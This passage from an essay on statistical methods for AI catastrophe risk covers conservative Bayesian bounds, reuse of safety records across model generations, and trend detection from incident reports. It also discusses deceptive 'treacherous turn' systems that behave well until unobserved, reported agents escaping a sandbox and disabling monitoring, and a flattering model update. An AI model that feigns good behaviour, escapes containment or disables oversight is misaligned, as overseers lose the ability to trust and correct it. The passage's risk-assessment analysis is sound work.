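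They also argue that a good track record would not help. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about 100 million questions to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

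This exaggerates the difficulty of scoring. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their logarithmic scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart. If all the questions concern events that rare, about 1,000 are enough. But nobody can assemble 1,000 resolved questions about AI catastrophes, and forecasters who do well on other rare events may have no special skill at predicting these. The lack of comparable events is therefore a stronger objection than the difficulty of scoring.

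Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also has an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an uncertain forecaster will report the high end of a range. In a footnote, they more accurately describe the incentive as being to report the mean. The mean of a skewed distribution can be far above the median, but it is the right number for calculating an expected loss.

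They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. But who has to justify a policy has no bearing on whether the estimates are biased upwards. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, critics cannot be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also do some good if it is high.

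Another reader pointed out that the probability of a disaster depends on what people do to prevent it, so in any elicitation on AI, a low estimate may simply mean that the expert expects strong safeguards. Whoever writes the question has to state which safeguards to assume, as the NRC did when it told its panel to assume that current inspections and oversight would continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively against using a single extinction probability to justify a costly policy. Their argument is weaker against panels that estimate the steps leading to a smaller catastrophe, because some of those estimates can be proved wrong by logs and tests. For a similar reason, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, provided that the outcome is clear and matters in practice. They agreed, for example, with a 96% forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that machines would match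 human intelligence before 2040, but thought it was of little use because the question defined intelligence by exam results. Where experts still disagree by a factor of 100 about a step that nobody can test, an analyst can report what follows from each view instead of averaging them.

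## Conclusions that hold for every reasonable prior

Assessors who cannot agree on a whole prior may still agree on part of one. For example, they might all accept an 80% chance that a safeguard's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 demands. In conservative Bayesian inference, they start from such a belief and calculate the least favourable posterior that any prior consistent with it could produce. Salako and Zhao used this method to allow for dependent tests, but its simplest version assumes independent trials and needs little more than Bayes' rule.

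### The worst prior that fits one belief

Let x be the unknown probability that a system fails in one trial. Assessors start with confidence θ that x is at most ε, a demanding engineering goal. They want to know how confident they can be that x is at most p, a less demanding target, after n trials without a failure. The probability of seeing no failures in those trials is (1 − x)^n, which falls as x rises.

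Imagine an adversary who wants to make the target look as doubtful as possible without contradicting the assessors:

- The adversary has to put probability θ somewhere between 0 and ε, and puts all of it at ε. Of the systems that meet the goal, those are the least likely to produce a clean record, so the record supports them least.
- The remaining 1 − θ has to go above ε. Anything between ε and p would count in favour of the target, so the adversary puts it all just above p. A system that barely misses the target is more likely to pass every trial than one that misses it by a lot.

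Bayes' rule then gives

guaranteed confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The numerator is the probability that the system meets the goal and passes all n trials. The denominator adds the probability that it misses the goal but still passes them all. Any other prior with the same θ gives at least this much confidence.

As an example, suppose that θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, and that a system has passed 1,000 trials without a failure. The chance of this record is 90.5% if the system fails once in 10,000 trials on average, and 36.8% if it fails once in 1,000. Multiplying these chances by the prior probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.724 and 0.074. The first is about 91% of the total, so the clean record raises confidence in the target from 80% to at least about 91%.

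| Starting confidence θ | Guaranteed confidence after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 91% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 96% | 830 |

The rule of three requires about 3,000 trials without an incident, regardless of prior beliefs. This is close to the number needed with a starting confidence of 50%.

### Why the record cannot supply the starting confidence

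If the assessors chose 80% partly because the system had already passed those 1,000 trials, the formula would count the same trials twice. The method also can't produce a θ from clean trials. Even after a billion clean trials, the guaranteed confidence that x is at most 1 in 10,000 is still 80%, because the worst-case prior can put 80% of the probability at 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above it, where a clean record is practically as likely. For any bound below ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

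The starting confidence has to come from other evidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest that a maker of driverless cars might get it from the car's safety subsystem. Many designs include one that only has to bring the car to a safe stop, and it can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods, without machine learning. The maker could ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, proved to have no dangerous faults after long use. Failure-free runs in simulation would add to that confidence.

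Frontier developers have no such fraction. A sandbox serves roughly the same purpose as the car's safety subsystem, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped one through an unknown flaw in its only external connection. A design that looks sound is therefore not enough to justify a high θ for containment.

The same formula works for a Poisson rate if e^(−εT) and e^(−pT) replace the two powers. In the invented example, suppose assessors are 70% confident that the rate is at most 0.01 catastrophes per developer-year. After 15 developer-years without a catastrophe, they can be at least 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1, and at least 73% confident that it is at most 0.02.

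### Driverless cars before and after a death

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question of how far driverless cars must travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. Their engineering goal was a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate. With 90% starting confidence that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as humans, whereas Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million. With 10% starting confidence, the distance rises to 476 million miles, so the cautious method can require either less or more evidence than the standard one.

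Earlier work on conservative Bayesian inference dealt only with records without failures, such as those of nuclear protection systems. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records with a few failures, because driverless cars have already had crashes and deaths. The table shows the distance driverless cars must travel to give 95% confidence that their death rate is at most 0.41 per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the human rate. The figures for one death come from Zhao and colleagues, and the figures for no deaths follow from the formulas already given.

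| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 730 million | 1.15 billion |
| Conservative, 90% starting confidence | 190 million | 3.9 billion |

One death multiplies the mileage required under the conservative analysis by about 20. After 43 deaths, that analysis requires 79 billion miles to support even the much weaker claim that the rate is at most 80% of the human rate, compared with 6.4 billion under the uniform prior.

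The required mileage jumps because a death changes which prior is worst. A death is least likely if the cars almost never kill anyone, so the worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate that the assessors allow instead of at ε. Zhao and colleagues set that floor at one death in 10^15 miles, reasoning that even a perfect driver cannot prevent every tyre or engine failure. The floor has no effect on the guarantee before any deaths occur, but after a death, raising it to one in 10^12 would cut the required mileage from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion.

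They also consider a company that blames its first death on bad luck and asks to continue testing the same car. If the company had driven 69 million miles without a death before then, it would need about 1.5 billion more under their formula to restore its original claim. It would need very good evidence for its floor before a regulator accepted even that figure.

If the invented developers had had one catastrophe in their 15 developer-years, the guaranteed confidence in a rate of at most 0.1 would also be much lower. It would be about 1% instead of 90% with a floor of 0.0001 per developer-year, and 9% with a floor of 0.001. A 70% confidence in the goal would then no longer be enough to support the claim that the rate is at most 0.1 without further assumptions about the shape of the prior. This does not mean that the rate is probably above 0.1.

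All these results concern a system that does not change. For a replacement system, Zhao and colleagues add a stated confidence that it is no worse than the original.

They also warn that a prior chosen to be cautious about one question can be optimistic about another. In the worked example with θ = 0.8, suppose the assessors want the expected failure probability after only 100 clean trials. The prior that minimises confidence in the target gives about 0.0003. The prior that maximises the expected failure probability gives about 0.0009, because it puts the 20% near 1 in 100, where failures are much more frequent and a short clean run is still fairly likely. Assessors therefore have to find the worst prior separately for each question.

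### Adding beliefs and forecasting the next trials

A regulator may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about whether the system will fail in the next year. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. Assessors can divide the possible failure probabilities into as many intervals as they like and assign a probability to each. As the intervals get narrower, this lowest probability approaches the one a complete prior would give.

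One of Salako and Muhammad's comparisons shows how much the shape of a complete prior can affect the amount of testing needed. The aim is a 90% probability that the next 500 demands will all succeed. With a uniform prior, this takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, it takes about 49,000. After one failure, the totals are about 9,500 and 54,000. An assessor who uses the uniform prior avoids most of that testing by assuming that probability is spread evenly within each interval, which she may have no evidence for.

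These totals count the demands before a failure as well as those after it. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start again from zero.

With only two intervals, a single failure reduces the guarantee to zero, however many successes there are. The adversary can claim that the good systems never fail, which the failure rules out, and that all the others fail almost every time. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative. In their view, a zero means that the assessors' evidence doesn't exclude an absurdly bad system, and to get a higher number the assessors need grounds for believing that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Their logic is fair, but after a long run of successes,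 anyone with a less contrived prior would find it incredible that the system nearly always fails.

### Sets of probabilities and Lohn's two numbers

Conservative Bayesian inference is one of several methods that use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability distribution with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and update it by Bayes' rule. In one of its examples, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

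For the invented developers, the committee could consist of the optimist and the pessimist, whose prior mean rates were 0.002 and 0.2 catastrophes per developer-year. After 15 clean developer-years, their means are 0.0019 and 0.029. Their estimates now differ by a factor of 15, down from 100, which an average would not show.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, urges AI analysts to use another member of this family. He wants experts to state two numbers for an outcome. Belief is the strength of the evidence for it, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen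 sides might all have stars too. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains how belief functions like this one and lower probabilities both correspond to sets of probability distributions.

Giving a single probability of rolling a star requires a guess about the die's unseen sides. If stars are as common on them as on the seen sides, the probability is 1/3. If each unseen side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, it is 5/12.

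Lohn applies the same idea to a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. That estimate could reflect strong evidence both ways, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%, or almost no evidence, with Belief at 0.1% and Plausibility at 99.7%. The two positions call for different responses because more research could change the second much more easily.

Combining experts is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, Lohn's calculation gives a combined Belief of 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules treat the experts as independent sources, which is doubtful for people who have read the same papers.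 Lohn offers a different method for that case and acknowledges that the choice of rule can give strange results. He also notes that Belief and Plausibility may no longer be lower and upper limits on a probability after conflicting experts are combined. His two questions are therefore more useful for finding out what each expert means than for producing a joint number.

### Too loose to use, or honest about ignorance

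A range of probabilities settles a decision only if the break-even point lies outside the range. After the clean record, the optimist gives a 0.9% chance of at least one catastrophe next year across the five developers, and the pessimist gives 12%. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the chance is above 0.5%, they both support it. If the break-even point is 5%, only the pessimist supports it, and the regulator can't decide from the range alone.

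Some ranges also never shrink, however much evidence arrives. *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (Vallinder) examines this problem for people who admit every prior compatible with their evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids it. He describes priors for a coin that act like a certain number of imaginary tosses. If that number is 2, priors that start anywhere from 0 to 100% for heads will be within 2 percentage points of one another after 98 real tosses. If the number can be arbitrarily large, some priors in the set will hardly change, so the range won't narrow. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem for a similar reason, because the assessors commit themselves to θ. Without θ, the worst-case prior could lie entirely above the target, and no clean record would help.

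Another objection is that someone who uses a range of probabilities may turn down a sure profit when bets are offered one at a time. Suppose her probability for an event runs from 10% to 80%, and she accepts only bets that are favorable at every probability in that range. She will refuse a bet that pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't, and she will also refuse the reverse bet, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. The philosopher Adam Elga argued from sequences of choices that rational people need precise probabilities. Chandler disputes that Elga established this in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by judging related decisions together.

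The main argument for an imprecise answer is that a precise one would rest on invented information. Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that thinking harder cannot replace missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that priors chosen for convenience add unjustified assumptions. For example, the two gamma priors had the same mean and 95th percentile but updated very differently after a first catastrophe.

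This defence is strongest when someone wants credit for a safety record, because a claim that holds under the worst prior doesn't depend on a prior chosen for convenience. It is weaker when a regulator has to compare the costs and benefits of several policies, because she needs expected values, and those require weighting the possibilities rather than taking the worst case. A developer can still make up θ as easily as a whole prior, but θ is a single number that others can challenge. In the invented example, anyone who used the 15 clean developer-years to claim 95% confidence in a rate of at most 0.1 would have to explain why, before the record began, they were already 83% sure that it was at most 0.01.

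## Whether a clean record carries over to the next model

A clean record is easiest to interpret when the system stays the same, but frontier developers replace their models several times a year. By the time a record is long enough to be useful, much of it comes from models that are no longer in use.

Suppose the five invented developers switch to new models after their 15 developer-years without a catastrophe, and complete one more clean developer-year between them, which takes about ten weeks. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/16, or about 0.19 catastrophes per developer-year, if the old experience counts in full, and 3 per developer-year if it doesn't count at all.

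### Full reuse and full discard

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that engineers often choose one of these extremes. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to discarding the old record entirely. Under the standard, a record counts as "proven in use" evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). A retrained model would have to start again from zero. Salako and colleagues find this too strict because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable.

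Other rules rely on a comparison with the old system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. US regulators have a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires a changed railway system to be at least as safe as before. Neither rule specifies how much the old record should count if the assessor is only fairly sure that the comparison holds.

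Aircraft certification treats design changes part by part. Under US rules, a manufacturer can apply to change an approved design instead of seeking a new certificate. The changed aircraft must generally meet current standards, but areas the change does not affect can keep to older ones. The FAA approved the 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes, as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. This approach depends on engineers being able to tell which parts a change affects. Engineers can often tell this when they change the software around an AI model, such as its sandbox, but retraining the model could alter any of its behaviour.

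### Giving old evidence a weight

A compromise is to multiply the old exposure by a weight w between 0 and 1. Bayesian statisticians do this with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to the power w. For a clean record, the likelihood e^(−λT) becomes e^(−wλT), exactly as if the record had lasted wT instead of T. The upper bound is then

3 / (w × old exposure + new exposure)

| Weight on the 15 old developer-years | Effective exposure, with one new developer-year | 95% upper bound per developer-year |
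|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |

The main criticism of the method, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, is that the weight is hard to choose. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions of new data:

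w = d / (2ND + d)

N is the number of old observations, and d is the number of unknown parameters, which is 1 for a single failure rate. D measures how different the two systems are. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an old observation's probability under the old system's true rate and its probability under the new system's true rate.

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of test runs and its replacement in 12%. D is then about 0.002. If the developer has 1,000 old runs, the best weight is 0.2, so they count as 200 runs of the new model. If it has a million, the best weight is 0.00025, so they count as only 250. Adding more old runs cannot raise this count above d/(2D), here 250, because old runs give no information about how the new model differs. Giving the million runs full weight would be far worse than ignoring them, since the forecast would stay near 10% long after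 the new model's own results had pointed to 12%.

The formula requires a value for D, which nobody knows before the new model has run, although Reznik calculates that a rough estimate is enough. It also relies on large-sample approximations, so it is more useful for misbehaviour that is common in tests than for a record of 15 developer-years with no catastrophes.

Estimating the weight from the data doesn't solve the problem. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved for a broad class of statistical models that, as data accumulate, the estimated weight falls to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not rise to one if they match. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, found the same asymmetry. If all weights are equally plausible at first, the average weight is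 0.5, and even a perfect match raises it to 0.6 at most. They explain that evidence of similarity depends on the number of data sets rather than their size. Two generations of AI models provide only one comparison, however many hours each has run.

### The no-worse-than assumption

Choosing a weight may be harder for an assessor than judging whether a change made the system worse. Littlewood and colleagues express this judgement as a probability φ (phi), the assessor's confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one, and then apply conservative Bayesian inference.

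In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure probability is 11%, because the assessor cannot rule out that it fails every time. Ten clean tests reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. Further tests cannot bring it below 0.1%, because the old system might fail exactly once in 1,000 demands and the new one might be no better. A lower figure requires evidence that the old system was much better than that, such as reason to think it might have had no faults at all, which is hard to claim for a frontier model.

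They also warn against using the distribution for the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The resulting estimate is optimistic. In an example where the old system's average failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, this method gives 0.9 in 100,000 after 100,000 clean tests of the new system, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. The new system might have improved only if the old one was bad, and only enough to become mediocre, and clean tests take longer to rule out a mediocre system than a bad one.

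Zhao and colleagues combined the no-worse-than assumption with records from both systems. As in the single-system method, θ is the confidence that the old system meets a goal ε, p is the target for the new system, and f is the lowest failure rate that the assessors consider possible. If the old system has a clean record of length T₁ and the new one has a clean record of length T₂, the worst-case prior has three parts, written here for Poisson rates:

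- A = (θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(T₁ + T₂)), where both systems just meet the goal;
- B = (1 − θ) × e^(−p(T₁ + T₂)), where both just miss the target;
- C = (1 − φ) × e^(−fT₁ − pT₂), where the old system almost never failed but the new one just misses the target.

The guaranteed confidence that the new system meets the target is A/(A + B + C), or zero if φ is no higher than 1 − θ.

In the invented example, the assessors were 70% sure that the rate was at most 0.01 catastrophes per developer-year, and the 15 clean developer-years made them at least 90% sure that it was at most 0.1. With a floor of 0.0001, the table shows how much of that confidence carries over to the new models:

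| Confidence that the new models are no worse | Guaranteed confidence in a rate of at most 0.1, before the new models run | After 5 clean developer-years with the new models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 80% | 62% | 72% |
| 50% | 23% | 32% |
| 30% or less | 0% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to their driverless car after it had driven 69 million miles without a death. They calculated how many further miles an updated version would need to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. It needs none if the assessors are certain it is no worse than the original, 19 million if they are 99% sure and 170 million if they are 80% sure. The last figure is more than the original car needed, because the assessors began with 90% confidence that the original met a strict engineering goal, but for the update they have only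 the comparison with the original. They should also include any direct evidence about the new version, which Salako and colleagues found noticeably raises the guarantee.

A very long clean record can lower the guarantee. In the invented example with φ at 90%, the guarantee is 60% with no old record, 76% with 15 clean developer-years and 58% with 150. A record that long suggests that the old models almost never caused a catastrophe, so more of the possible rates for the new models would be worse than the old rate. Salako and colleagues call this worst case unreasonable, because experience rarely gives reason to think that an excellent old system makes a poor new one more likely. They advise assessors to look for further evidence that would rule it out.

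Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied a similar method to a car that drives in the same city in winter and then summer. Bad conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car fails no more often in summer. In their example, 1,000 clean winter trials give about as much evidence as 120 summer trials, and the benefit of more winter trials levels off.

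These figures need checking. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof, and Salako and colleagues' earlier formula gives about 160 trials instead of 120. For 200 clean summer trials and no winter record, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a guaranteed confidence of 84.4%, but one of the priors their assumptions allow gives only 82.7%. More importantly for AI, the car in this example does not change, and they leave changes to the system, such as software updates, to future work.

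All these methods require a reason to believe that the change did no harm. Salako and colleagues suggest several, including a better development process, the removal of known faults and an added safety monitor. Adding a monitor seems the best reason, because a system with an extra independent safeguard should fail only in cases where the old one would also have failed. That argument is weaker for AI agents, since some of OpenAI's were able to disable monitoring in 2026. Experienced engineers can also misjudge such comparisons. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused guidance equipment from Ariane 4 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would not place greater demands on it.

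### When the rate is rising

A single weight treats all past years alike, but if the rate is rising, the oldest years are the least relevant. Suppose that a developer's catastrophe rate doubles every year and will be λ next year. It was λ/2 last year, λ/4 the year before, and so on. The expected number of catastrophes over the past n years is

λ × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = λ × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

This is below λ for any n, so even an endless clean record would give no more evidence than one clean year at next year's rate.

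For the five invented developers, three clean years would count as 4.4 developer-years instead of 15. The upper bound on next year's rate would then be 0.69 catastrophes per developer-year, or 3.4 across all five developers. Even a hundred clean years would lower the bound only to 0.6 per developer-year, or three across all five.

If the rate grows by a factor of g each year, even an endless clean record counts as only 1/(g − 1) years. That is five years if the rate rises by 20% a year, and four months if it quadruples. If better safeguards instead halve the rate every year, each past year counts as more than one year, which a weight of at most 1 cannot represent. With that halving, the invented record would count as 70 developer-years, and the bound would fall to 0.043.

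An analyst cannot tell from the clean record which of these cases is true, because statistical tests for a trend require events. The analyst has to assume a growth rate and should show how the estimate changes with it.

### What carries over between AI models

Some catastrophic risks change less than others when a developer replaces a model. The risk of weight theft, for example, may stay much the same if the company's security doesn't change. The risk of losing control depends more on what the model can do. A model too weak to find the flaw that let OpenAI's agents escape in July 2026 could have run in the same sandbox for years without escaping, and its clean record would have been very weak evidence that the sandbox could hold a stronger model.

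Shared training methods give some reason to expect a new model to behave like the previous one, but even a small update can change behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that the results of its standard pre-release tests had generally looked good. The failure appeared with one version and largely disappeared when OpenAI restored the previous one, so a record that combined the two would not have described either version accurately.

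For these reasons, it makes more sense to weight the old record separately for each route to catastrophe than to use one weight for all of them. With 15 old developer-years and one new one, weighting the old years at 0.8 for theft gives an upper bound of 0.23 catastrophic thefts per developer-year. Weighting them at 0.1 for loss of control gives an upper bound of 1.2 such catastrophes per developer-year. The weights are guesses, but readers can challenge each one separately.

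A weight still doesn't describe a sudden jump very well. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the new models have the same catastrophe rate as the old ones, and a 20% chance that their rate is ten times as high. With the Jeffreys prior, the 15 clean developer-years gave an average rate of 0.033 and a 13% chance of at least one catastrophe across the five developers in the next year. Allowing for the jump raises the average to 0.093 and the chance to 21%. One clean year with the new models would reduce the probability of a jump from 20% to 12%.

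This mixture seems the best simple model for successive AI generations because it keeps the old record while allowing for a sudden change. The probability of a jump has to come from another source. Milder incidents could show whether earlier releases brought jumps, but Pawel and colleagues' argument implies that the strength of this evidence depends on the number of releases. If eight releases had brought no jumps, and the chance was the same each time, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a jump at the ninth would still be 31%.

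### Systems that might behave well until failure pays

All the methods above assume that past good behaviour is at least some evidence of future good behaviour. A capable AI system could break this assumption without any change to the model. If it had goals that its developers would reject, and understood that they would retrain it or shut it down for acting on them, it would do better to behave well until it could succeed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

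If a system waits perfectly, its record looks the same as that of a safe one. A clean record can even make a waiting system more probable, because it counts against systems that would have misbehaved openly:

| Type of system | Prior probability | Chance of a clean record | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Openly dangerous | 35% | 5% | 3% |
| Waiting | 5% | 100% | 7% |

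The probabilities are invented, but the ratio of safe to waiting systems stays at 12 to 1 however long the clean record lasts. This resembles the worst case that Salako and colleagues considered unreasonable, in which poor performance follows an excellent old record. That case may be unreasonable for cars, but an AI system, unlike a car, might behave differently once its testers stop watching.

One reply is that perfect patience is difficult. Models would probably become able to form such plans before they were good at hiding them, and many copies would have to wait without a mistake. Suppose a waiting system makes a premature attempt in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and monitoring catches half of these attempts. If the tasks are independent, the chance of catching none in 100,000 tasks is less than 1%. A clean record is therefore good evidence against careless waiting systems, provided that the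 monitoring works. But the tasks may not be independent, because copies of one model may all show the same restraint. The record also provides no evidence against a system that never slips.

Developers can also create situations in which a model appears to have something to gain from misbehaving. For example, they could give an agent what looks like an unguarded copy of its own weights and see whether it tries to take them. Good behaviour in such a test is much more informative than good behaviour in ordinary work, where a model waiting for an opportunity has nothing to gain from misbehaving. The test fails if the model recognizes it as a test. Evidence from the model's internal workings would depend less on whether the model chooses to reveal its plans, but methods for detecting such plans are not yet reliable.

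A third reply is that although a clean record cannot rule out waiting systems, this is no reason to think that they are common. The 5% in the table has to come from evidence about how training shapes a model's goals. The argument also applies only to catastrophes that a system causes on purpose. A clean record is still relevant to accidents and to attacks by people who misuse a model, since neither depends on the model waiting for an opportunity.

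## Detecting a rising rate from a few reports a year

Regulators cannot detect a trend from a record with no catastrophes, so they have to look for one in milder incidents, which happen more often. But a regulator who receives only a few reports a year will usually take several years to detect even a doubling of the rate.

Statisticians measure this weakness by a test's power, which is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size.

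### An alarm with a known baseline

Suppose a regulator knows from long experience to expect two reports a year, and investigates whenever a calendar year brings six or more. By the Poisson formula, the chance of six or more reports in a year at the old rate is 1.7%, so there is a false alarm about once every 60 years. If the rate doubles to four a year, six or more reports arrive in only 21% of years, and the regulator takes 4.7 years on average to detect the change. If the rate triples, six or more arrive in 55% of years.

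Lowering the alarm catches more real changes but also causes more false alarms:

| Reports in a year that set off the alarm | False alarm, rate still 2 | Detection, rate now 4 | Detection, rate now 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 37% | 71% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% | 94% |

The chance of a false alarm also grows over time. If the underlying rate stays constant for ten years, an alarm set at six reports a year has a 15% chance of going off at least once, and an alarm set at five has a 42% chance.

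Counting more events improves detection much more than lowering the alarm threshold. If the regulator also collected near misses, and these averaged 20 a year, an alarm at 31 would detect a doubling of the rate in more than 90% of years, with a false-alarm chance of about 1.3% a year.

These figures assume that reports are independent. If reports came in pairs, with one pair a year on average, the expected number would still be two, but the chance of a false alarm at six reports would rise from 1.7% to 8%. Paired reports are plausible for AI, since one company's disclosure can lead another to check its own systems.

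### When the baseline is unknown

No AI regulator has a long record from which to calculate a baseline rate. Six reports in three years would suggest two a year, but the 95% interval for the rate would run from 0.7 to 4.4. If the true rate were a constant three a year, the alarm at six reports would go off falsely in 8% of years.

The standard solution is to compare two periods directly. Let m be the unknown expected number of reports in each of two equal periods. If the rate has not changed, the probability of k₁ reports followed by k₂ is the product of two Poisson probabilities with mean m. The total, n, follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2m. Dividing the first probability by the probability of that total gives

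n! / (k₁! × k₂!) × (1/2)^n

The unknown m has cancelled out. Given the total, the reports behave like n tosses of a fair coin, with heads for the later period and tails for the earlier one. A rise from two reports to nine corresponds to nine heads in 11 tosses, and at least nine heads occur in 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, or 3.3%.

At the one-sided 5% level, which allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, these are the smallest increases that count as a detection:

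| Reports in the first period | Reports needed in the second | Chance of at least that many with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 4.6% |

With one year of data on each side of the change, the test detects a doubling from two to four reports a year only 9% of the time and a tripling 26% of the time.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, calculated how much data such tests need for 80% power. A common approximation gives about 54 events for a doubling, or nine years on each side at two reports a year before the change. Their exact calculation gives ten years on each side. Converted to a baseline of two reports a year, their results are:

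| True change in reports per year | Years needed on each side | Expected reports in all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 33 | 165 |
| 2 to 4 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 to 6 | 3.5 | 28 |

They also proposed a more powerful alternative, the E-test. It estimates a common rate from both periods, then calculates how often two Poisson counts at that rate would differ by at least as much as the observed ones, relative to their estimated spread. In their example, from 1940, a buyer finds no weed seeds in a sample of clover seed before shipping and three in an equal sample on arrival. The chance of a difference at least this large in either direction is 25% under the coin-toss test and 8.8% under the E-test. Counting only increases, the E-test gives 4.4%, so a rise from zero to three would be significant at the 5% level.

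The E-test can slightly exceed its stated false-alarm rate. Its advantage over the coin-toss test is greatest when counts are very low, but to detect a doubling from two reports a year, both tests need ten years of data before the change and ten years after.

### Methods that use more of the information

Counting reports by year discards their dates within the year, and testing each year's count separately ignores whether the previous year's count was almost high enough to trigger an alarm. Several methods use some of this lost information.

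A sequential test evaluates the evidence continuously instead of at a fixed date. To compare a rate of four a year with a rate of two, the analyst doubles the likelihood ratio at each report and multiplies it by e^(−2), or 0.135, for each year that passes. She concludes that the rate is four if the ratio reaches 16, and two if it falls to 0.21. These limits correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. If the rate is four, the test takes about two and a half years on average, compared with about four and a half for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. However, the test assumes one rate for the whole period. If the rate doubles only after three quiet years, the test will probably have already ended with the conclusion that the rate is two, and the analyst will miss the rise.

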